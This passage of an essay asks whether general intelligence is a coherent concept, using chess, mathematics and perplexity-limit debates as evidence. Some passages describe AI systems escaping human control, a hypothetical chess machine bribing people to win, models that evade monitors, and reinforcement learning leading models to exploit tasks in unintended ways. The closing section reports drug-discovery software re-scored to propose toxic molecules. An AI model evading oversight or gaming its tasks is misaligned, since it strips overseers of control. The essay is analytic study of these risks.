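A second argument in the paper doesn't depend on the theorem. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a specialist should beat it at any one of them. With 100 units of energy, for example, a specialist spends all 100 on its only task, while a system with a thousand tasks has an average of a tenth of a unit for each.

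This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common. But a student who learns algebra doesn't have to learn it again for physics, economics and engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure, and that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. They give AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, as an example of what concentrating on one task can achieve, and doubt that a machine which also folded laundry would match it. (Whether specialists keep their lead in practice is a separate, empirical question.)

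### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up artificial general intelligence as a goal and aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. They define it as the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, except that they refuse to call the ability general and don't want humans to be the benchmark.

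They reject the existing definitions of general intelligence. They argue that Legg and Hutter's is not feasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, and that Hendrycks and colleagues' is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. They also argue that OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, would need an ever-growing set of tests.

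The first complaint seems unfair to Legg and Hutter. Their score is a matter of degree, so one system can score higher than another even if none can reach the maximum. The new proposal also shares a problem with the definitions it replaces. Someone has to define "useful" tasks and decide how much each one counts when one system learns languages faster and another learns surgery faster. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of usefulness open.

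None of this weakens the argument about superintelligence much. Bostrom's comparison depends on humans having a wider range of abilities than gorillas, and a machine having a wider range than humans. LeCun could call all three specialized without changing the comparison, because "general" in this argument means "more general than the alternatives".

The proposed goal is close to what worries Bostrom. A machine that could learn to exceed humans at *any* task humans can do could learn to exceed them at persuasion, hacking, military planning and AI research. If it also learned quickly, starting without those skills would matter little. A reader could accept every claim that Goldfeder and colleagues make about human specialization and still be more worried after reading their definition.

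The dispute could still matter indirectly. Some who deny that general intelligence exists expect the best AI systems to be combinations of specialized programs, with engineers designing how they coordinate. If AI develops that way, a broad range of abilities might belong to a collection of programs and the people running them, which could be easier to supervise than a single broad agent. And if specialists always outperform generalists, defenders could use them against a generalist that tried to take control. But these are predictions about engineering, and they don't follow from the claim that nobody has truly general intelligence.

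LeCun's own reassurance doesn't depend on specialization either. He said in the interview that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. That claim is about what machines will want, so it would apply equally to a perfectly general intelligence.

### One scale or many abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe in general intelligence but do not think anyone can measure it on a single scale. They accept that some systems can reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments than others, but there are a great many kinds of both, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. They write that one method of combining them might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible would give a very different figure.

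A simplified example has only two abilities, each with a score out of 100:

| System | Language | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, planning counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 65 | 56.7 |
| Q | 50 | 70 | 60 | 63.3 |
| R | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

P is more intelligent than Q if the two abilities count equally, and less intelligent if planning counts double. Nothing about P or Q determines which weights are right. Real minds have many more than two abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that they all belong together. For instance, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear why that should be part of the same thing as solving verbal puzzles.

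They apply the same reasoning to IQ tests. Language models already score above the human average on them, but this doesn't show that the models have human-level intelligence. Among people, the ability to solve such puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, but nobody can assume that it does in a machine with a completely different design.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. The term comes from savant syndrome, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to that label. Schneider's examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are broader than a chess engine but at the time struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Later models are also uneven. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-2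 and ARC-AGI-3.

Schneider therefore warns that people who wait for AI to seem human before worrying about superintelligence may wait too long. A savant system may never behave like an ordinary person, because it would have to improve at its weakest tasks and get worse at its best ones. AI may therefore skip the recognizable human-level stage that many people expect between narrow AI and superintelligence.

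Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such lopsided systems are much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. That forecast may be right, but their argument about scales doesn't show that superintelligence is incoherent. In the table, R scores higher than both P and Q whatever the weights are, because it is better at everything. A machine that clearly met Bostrom's definition would likewise score higher than humans on almost any reasonable weighting. The missing scale matters when comparing lopsided systems.

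Whether general intelligence exists also matters for predictions of an intelligence explosion, because plotting exponential growth in intelligence requires a scale for measuring it. Chalmers's version of the argument largely avoids this problem because it starts from a single measurable ability, such as programming skill.

The psychologist Steven Pinker went further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel, calling the concept of general intelligence meaningless in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson published the debate on his blog, beginning with *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker accepted that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, but compared the resulting number to a car's horsepower, which is real but doesn't explain how the car moves. He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can list those powers and would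 recognize them on sight, he argued, but that doesn't mean there is one thing called "superpower" that could be scaled up until somebody had them all. Real machines that fly or see X-rays each use their own technology.

Aaronson answered with an example instead of a definition. He would happily call a machine superintelligent if it could think as Einstein did but thousands of times faster, whatever its mechanism. This is a good reply to the charge that the word is meaningless, but it leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine. Pinker's comparison suggested that scaling up one method wouldn't produce one, since each power would need its own method. That looks less plausible now than it did in 2022, because a single model such as GPT-6 Astra can write programs, converse and work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

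Another objection, made by Müller and Cannon (2021) in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, is that the argument for AI risk works only by using "intelligence" in two different senses. One premise is that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control. Another is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to win chess games. Müller and Cannon argue that this thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. But they think the premise about superintelligence requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to question whether one's goals are worth pursuing. A machine with that ability might conclude that winning chess games isn't very important.

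The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the standard argument survives, and he seems to be right. To escape human control, a machine needs to understand people, computers and institutions and to plan around them. All of this is skill at finding means to a goal, in many environments instead of one. Russell and Norvig's imaginary chess machine bribes the audience in order to win, which requires no judgment about whether winning is worthwhile. Both premises can therefore use "intelligence" in the same sense, as the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.

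The machine might also reflect on its goals, but it would have to judge them by its own standards. A parent who wonders whether to stop loving their children will usually decide against it, because their love makes them want to continue. A machine that cared only about chess could understand every human objection to its goal and find none of them persuasive. Müller and Cannon could still be right if there are moral truths that motivate any sufficiently reflective mind, but the argument for that has to come from moral philosophy, not from the definition of intelligence.

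### Do AI abilities rise together?

Pinker's horsepower comparison refers to an old finding about people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many kinds of mental test. They summarize it with a single number, the common factor g, which accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible.

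The share of variation that one number can explain depends on how closely the tests are correlated. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests are unrelated, the correlation between them, r, is 0, and the best single number explains 10% of the variation in scores. If r is 0.4, roughly typical of human mental tests, the best single number explains 46%. If r is 0.78, it explains about 80%.

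Studies of language models have found shares at the high end of this range. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance in performance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores and three explained about 97%. By this standard, the models in these studies were easier to rank on one scale than people are.

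The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for comparing models over time. The score would be useless if the benchmarks ranked the models in unrelated orders.

This is real evidence against the idea that every AI ability develops separately. It suggests that a developer who makes a language model much better at mathematics will probably improve it at other things too, so models may become broadly capable without anybody aiming for it. But it is much weaker evidence for a single mental faculty inside the models, because differences in size and training data could produce the same correlation. Larger models with more and better data tend to do better at almost everything. If twenty abilities were entirely separate but all improved with the amount the developer spent, their scores would rise together, and one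 number would explain most of the differences between models.

The result also depends on which systems the studies compare. They cover language models, which resemble one another far more than they resemble Stockfish or a self-driving car. If a study included all three kinds of system, skill at chess would no longer correlate with skill at language, because Stockfish would be the best at chess and cannot read.

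A common factor describes how systems differ, and we can infer little from it about what any of them can do. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. A test that every model fails produces no differences in scores, so it can't reduce the share of variance that one factor explains. Models could therefore all lack the same major ability and still fit perfectly on a single scale.

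### OpenAI's proposal to limit one number

Whether one number can stand for general ability became a practical question in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a number that AI developers could use to compare their models and agree on safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

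A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually appeared, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which is 2 here, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss". They usually measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and before further training in reasoning and following instructions.

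Pachocki thinks prediction is the source of other skills. A good predictor can compress text, because likely tokens need fewer bits to store, and doing this well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. Predicting the next move in a printed chess game requires some knowledge of chess, and predicting the next line of a program requires knowledge of what the program is for. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could serve as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence". He proposes that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

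OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its own models to support the idea. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, writing that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level, in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

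The same figures also show that perplexity can miss progress. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years after GPT-4, differed little from it in perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

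| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by up to 22 points. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The pattern is milder among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

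Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the limit. Suppose a developer adds a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary and trains the model to give it a probability of one half every time. This halves the probability of every real token, which adds 0.69 to the log-perplexity and makes the model look much worse, but anyone who uses the model can ignore the extra token. An auditor would catch this trick, but a subtler one might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary design choice.

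Honest developers would also have trouble comparing their models, because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each a probability of one quarter, while another splits it into 200 tokens and gives each a probability of one half. Both give the whole passage a probability of 2^(−200), so they predict it equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing perplexity per token would put them closer to any limit. Supporters of the proposal replied that this is easy to correct, which seems right, since developers can divide a passage's log-probability by its number of characters instead of tokens.

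Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide some independent support for this, having found that reinforcement learning made models substantially more likely to exploit tasks in unintended ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions the related problem that developers could spend the pause finding better ways to train.

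A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a perfectly enforced limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

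Perplexity also fits badly with what OpenAI wants to limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called on 30 November for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits require a scale that can rank both people and machines. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even quite small language models. Measured by perplexity, AI overtook humans years ago, when it was still far behind them at most other things. Superhuman text prediction, like superhuman chess, was possible without superhuman general ability.

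Kaplan wants to replace the single limit with several measures. One is a capability score such as the Epoch index, which developers would calculate after all training is finished. The others would test whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. So he still summarizes general ability in one number, and his main evidence against perplexity is that it disagrees with another such number. But his other two measures concern specific abilities that could make a model dangerous, and a regulator could use them without deciding how intelligent the model is overall.

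## Whether narrow methods grow into general systems

The models that Pachocki and Kaplan want to measure are already broad, and nobody made them by improving a chess engine. Stockfish has become far stronger over the years but still only plays chess. But researchers reuse methods for new tasks, so a method might become more general even if every program it produces stays narrow. In 2017 a Go program prompted debate about whether this was happening.

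### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Plaat recalls that experts had expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo had learned partly from games between human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, passed human strength within three days and became the strongest version yet. (AlphaZero followed two months later and applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi.)

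Yudkowsky thought this settled part of an old debate. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to need much accumulated knowledge and many special-purpose components, which companies across the economy would develop and sell to one another. Each laboratory would then depend on parts made by others, so none could get far ahead.

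*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that simple, general methods can overtake human knowledge very quickly, even without a machine that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and got a better player. AlphaGo Zero was also simpler than AlphaGo, using one neural network instead of two. He admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

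Yudkowsky also anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system, so a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself, whereas the outside world may contain many facts that a machine can only discover slowly. He thought this was a weak assumption to risk the world on, since people learn the same facts from one another.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outdo people on particular tasks. Sorting algorithms are superhuman at putting lists in order, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, is superhuman at some kinds of prediction. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. But most useful software combines simple tools in very complicated ways, and programmers spend much of their effort managing the complexity. Hanson thought a system with abilities as broad as the world economy's would probably need an enormous amount of varied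 detail, and that one elegant program for one board game couldn't show otherwise.

The evidence available in 2017 favored Hanson's side of this exchange. AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program didn't need human knowledge of Go, but we can infer little from that about medicine or law. The history of game programs also gave Hanson some support. Plaat writes that chess, Atari video games and Go "required surprisingly diverse techniques", and describes AlphaGo as the product of decades of work by many researchers.

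But Hanson also said that better evidence of how much complexity a broad system needs would come from looking at broad systems. In 2017 the human brain was the only good example, and language models are now another. Developers use much the same network design for conversation, translation and programming, and most of the learning comes from one task, predicting text. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity these models needed, and that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own had been.

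That seems right about the programs, though the varied detail has moved from the code into the training data. A language model starts by absorbing a huge part of what people have written down, the kind of knowledge AlphaGo Zero did without when it started with only the rules. Language models therefore count against Hanson's expectation that companies would have to build in the content piece by piece, and against Yudkowsky's verdict in the 2017 post that "our accumulated skills are crap".

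### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a similar lesson from the whole history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin.

His explanation is that computing power gets cheaper exponentially, but the amount available looks roughly constant over the few years of a typical research project. Researchers who want results within those years do best by building in what people already know about the task. Suppose a program full of expert knowledge scores 60 on some test and gains two points a year as its developers write more rules. A general learning program scores 30 but gains five points a year as computing gets cheaper. When a three-year project ends, the expert program leads by 66 to 45. After ten years they are level at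 80, and from then on the general program is ahead.

Sutton thinks general methods have repeatedly beaten programs built on human knowledge. Deep Blue's massive search dismayed researchers who had tried to give chess programs a human understanding of the game. They complained that brute force wasn't a general strategy and wasn't how people played. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and shapes, then discarded them for neural networks that learn their own. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only the methods a machine needs to make its own discoveries, chiefly search and learning.

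Chess fits Sutton's lesson less neatly than he suggests. Grandmasters helped to tune Deep Blue's scoring of positions, and Stockfish owes much of its strength to search techniques that programmers refined for chess over decades. More importantly, a general method can still produce a narrow system. Every winner in Sutton's examples was a specialist. Deep Blue, for instance, couldn't transcribe speech. We can use the lesson to predict which kind of specialist will win, but predicting one system that does everything requires the further claim that a single network can learn many tasks together and do each of them well.

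### General models at the chessboard

One way to check that claim is to test a general model on a specialized task. Chess is suitable because its rules are exact and an engine can grade every move.

When people had ChatGPT play Stockfish in late 2022, it made elementary blunders and illegal moves, and The Spectator compared the contest to "watching a floundering lion fight a shark". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was better but still poor. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), it solved 19.5% of 1,000 puzzles and answered 18.3% of them with illegal moves. GPT-4o, which came out about a year after GPT-4, solved 50.1%. Claude 3 Opus rivalled GPT-4 at most other things but solved only 7.2%, so skill at chess did not simply follow from general ability.

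Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle held a three-day tournament for eight models. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* lists entrants from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. According to Chessdom, the models received the game as text and played without tools or move-checking software. OpenAI's o3 won, but it was still a weak player by human standards. *LLM Chess* (2025) ranked more than 50 models by their play against an opponent that moved at random, and only the strongest reasoning models beat it consistently. Against a chess engine, o3 on a low reasoning setting had a rating of 758.

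Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, its announcement of the Kaggle project, that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". The gap has since narrowed. In February, Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. By April, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among 265 models on another list, with a rating of 1869, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

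The most informative figures come from *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), by the Princeton researchers Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen. They had each model play 32 games against eight engines of different strengths and converted the results to the rating scale of Lichess, a popular chess website. The table also includes Queen, their own combination of a language model and an engine's neural network, and that network by itself. The network's rating comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

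| Player | Kind | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network from Leela Chess Zero | specialist | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | human | 2730 |
| Queen | combination | 2697 |
| Median international master | human | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general model | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general model | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | general model | 1822 |

Lichess ratings run higher than tournament ratings, so these numbers aren't comparable with Magnus Carlsen's 2839. Gemini 3.1 Pro now plays respectable chess, which would have seemed implausible in 2022. But it would still be expected to score only about one point in a hundred games against Leela's network, even when the network plays without search. GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out too late for this comparison and may be stronger. Developers rarely disclose how much chess they include in training, so some of the improvement may come from deliberate training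 on chess rather than from general ability.

The general models look much closer to the specialists when they face one position at a time. On 1,000 positions from human games, Queen avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time and Gemini 89.0%. But a game has many moves, and if each carried the same independent risk, Queen would get through 40 moves without a serious mistake about 31% of the time (0.971⁴⁰) and Gemini about 1% (0.89⁴⁰). Small differences in reliability would grow in the same way over any long task in which one mistake can cause failure.

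### Remembering moves or working them out

A language model might play decent chess because it has read millions of games. That would be much less interesting than working out good moves, because memory is no help in a situation that nobody has written about. Pleiss and colleagues tried to separate the two. They couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they used 1,500 positions that differed in how likely the models were to have seen anything similar:

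- 500 familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players
- 500 less familiar positions, reached by making ten random legal moves for each side, and absent from the database
- 500 strange positions, made by scattering the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board at random

Each model had to name the best move. Stockfish then scored the position before and after the move, from the point of view of the player who made it, and the difference gave the loss in centipawns:

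loss = min(max(0, before − after), 1000)

If a position is worth +40 before a move and −60 after it, the move has lost 100 centipawns, or one pawn. An illegal move loses 1,000, the same as getting checkmated.

Both of the newest models in the study followed the same pattern:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
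| Familiar | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| Less familiar | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Strange | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better than random legal play in the strange positions, even after the researchers excluded its illegal moves. In familiar positions its legal moves were about four times as good as random ones.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, and they are right to. Strange positions may simply be harder to play well, but a bishop moves the same way in all of them. Somebody who has really learned the rule should not forget it because the pieces are in odd places. (Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers in invalid notation, which the study also counted as illegal. The overall pattern held when the researchers scored the moves in a second notation.)

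Pleiss and colleagues also suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, which is less convincing. Most of their tests used the lowest reasoning setting available. When GPT-5 reasoned at a moderate setting, its average loss in strange positions fell by 65%, from about 846 centipawns to 299. They emphasise that this was 25 times its loss in familiar positions, up from 16 times. But the ratio rose only because the loss in familiar positions fell by a larger proportion, from about 51 centipawns to 12. In absolute terms, reasoning helped far more in the strange positions, where memory was useless. Leela, the specialist engine, also did about 14 times worse in its hardest set of positions than in its easiest, and it never made an illegal move. So a steep rise in losses does not by itself show that a player relies on memory.

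Another test, Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), consists of 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, each with a single best move. Models could use up to a million tokens of reasoning per puzzle. A model that could only repeat moves it had seen would do little better than guessing, which would succeed perhaps once in thirty attempts. The best model in December 2025 scored a little under 40%. Five experienced human players tried 20 puzzles each and scored between 40% and 75%. The humans' puzzles were slightly harder than average, and 20 is a small sample, but the best model seems to have been close to the level of the weakest of these players.

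Language models do work things out, but much less reliably than they remember. This weakness is shrinking in some areas. Pleiss and colleagues cite the leading models' early failure on ARC-AGI-3 as further evidence of poor generalization, but ARC Prize has since found that GPT-6 Astra does far better. No comparable result exists for Astra in strange chess positions, so it is hard to say whether it has improved there too.

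### General models with specialists inside or beside them

In most of these tests the model could not use tools, which makes sense if the aim is to measure its own skill. Outside a test, a general model with access to a computer can easily run Stockfish. It can also work more closely with a specialist program than that.

Queen, for example, combines a network from Leela Chess Zero that processes chess positions with a small language model that knew almost no chess. Bhaskar and colleagues froze both and trained a set of connections that let the language model use the network's internal representation of the board. They began with simple questions, such as which pieces stand on a certain file, and moved on to questions about the position up to eight moves later. Then they fine-tuned the language model on 15,000 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

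After that, Queen improved by a process similar to AlphaZero's. It proposed three moves in a position and explained the positions that would follow. Another language model merged these explanations into a better account of the original position. Stockfish filtered out the bad accounts, and Queen trained on the rest. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

Novaknown's headline figure is the language model's rating of only 514 without the engine network, but comparing this with 2697 is misleading. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network at the early stage, when the complete system rated 1782. The 514 is also the lowest rating their calculation can give, assigned to a player that loses all 32 games. A version that kept the network without training the language model to read it also scored 514, so the network gave no measurable benefit until the language model learned to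 understand it.

Even afterwards, Queen was 290 points weaker than the network it relied on, which gives it an expected score of about 16% against that network. It gained the ability to explain its moves, but it isn't especially good at that. On a five-point scale for the accurate use of chess concepts, Queen scored 2.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker player, scored 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, and may have favoured its own work.

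A general model can also write a specialized program. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives language models one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The models can compile their code, run practice games against programs of various strengths and read reports on what happened. Only the finished program, which is as narrow as Stockfish, plays in the matches.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs in the October edition, McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), but they won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. The comparison is harsh because the models had only an hour, while the human programmers had far longer. The models that practised most against strong opponents tended to score highest, which suggests that more time would help. So far, general models are better at quickly writing decent specialist programs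 than at matching the best ones.

Developers can also make a general model more specialized by training it further. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, to play chess nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. Such training doesn't always work. C1-4B, another small language model trained for chess, lost every game when Bhaskar and colleagues tested it.

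### Mathematics

General models have progressed much further in mathematics than in chess, and a method from board games helped start that progress. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a system called AlphaProof on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. It treated a proof as a kind of game in which each step was a move, and Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, determined whether the move was legal.

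At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal language for proofs, and the system took up to three days to solve some of them, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

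A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, and their 35 points met the gold-medal standard. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and finished within the contest's time limit. Google DeepMind had still given its model some specialist preparation, including a collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems, but neither model needed Lean or a separate program for geometry.

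General models have since begun contributing to research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The same model fills in tax forms, writes software and operates a web browser. This is the clearest case so far of broad training overtaking a specialist approach, and it came within about two years of AlphaProof's silver medal.

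Specialized systems kept an advantage in formal proof for longer. In April 2026, Harmonic's Aristotle, a system designed to prove theorems in Lean, led six models on the ArXivLean test with 17.07%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That was five months before GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence about whether specialized systems still led at the end of the year.

General models overtake specialists at mathematics but lose to them at chess, probably in part because mathematics is less self-contained. A mathematician has to understand the question, recall results from distant fields, choose a promising idea and explain the argument, and training on text helps with all of these. A chess engine needs none of these skills. It has to examine millions of positions without error, and a program that does only that will be very hard to beat with one that reasons in words.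 In the study by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote the equivalent of about 50 pages of reasoning for each strange position and still lost the equivalent of three pawns per move on average.

Being the best at mathematics also doesn't make a model the best at everything. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee separates the Epoch Capabilities Index into subjects. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences between two general models are modest, and much smaller than the difference between a chess engine and a language model.

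### Where the specialists remain

Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting look more like chess, in that general language models do not seem to have replaced the specialized systems. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had measured in laboratories. Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, from 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Neither the data nor the answers are mainly text. Both systems still support Sutton's argument, because they learn from large amounts of data instead of relying on rules that experts wrote by hand.

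General training has therefore displaced specialist training mostly where people work in words, symbols or code. It has made much less difference where the task is a fixed calculation that must be done quickly, cheaply and millions of times. Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialization holds up fairly well for these calculations. Such tasks are unlikely to disappear, since even a very capable general model could run a chess engine instead of imitating one.

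Hofstadter imagined programs that could both play chess and discuss poetry. Such programs now exist, but programs that can only play chess easily beat them at it. Work on chess never led very directly to general intelligence. Learning by self-play was used in Go and later led to the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, but the broadest systems came mainly from training models to predict text.

The specialists' lead is also weak evidence about whether general systems are safe. A model rated 2201 at chess would lose to Stockfish if it played without help, but if it were allowed to use Stockfish, it could play as well as the engine.

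## Danger without generality, and generality without danger

Some specialist programs do more consequential things than play chess. If some of these are dangerous when people use them, a system doesn't have to be general to be dangerous. And if somebody could build a general system that never tried to achieve anything, generality might not be enough to make a system dangerous.

### Narrow tools in human hands

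Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, looks for new drugs with MegaSyn, a program that proposes and scores molecules. A molecule normally gains points for its predicted effect on a disease and loses points for its predicted toxicity. When the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked how somebody might misuse such software, the company's scientists changed the scoring to reward toxicity. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, published in 2022, reports that MegaSyn proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

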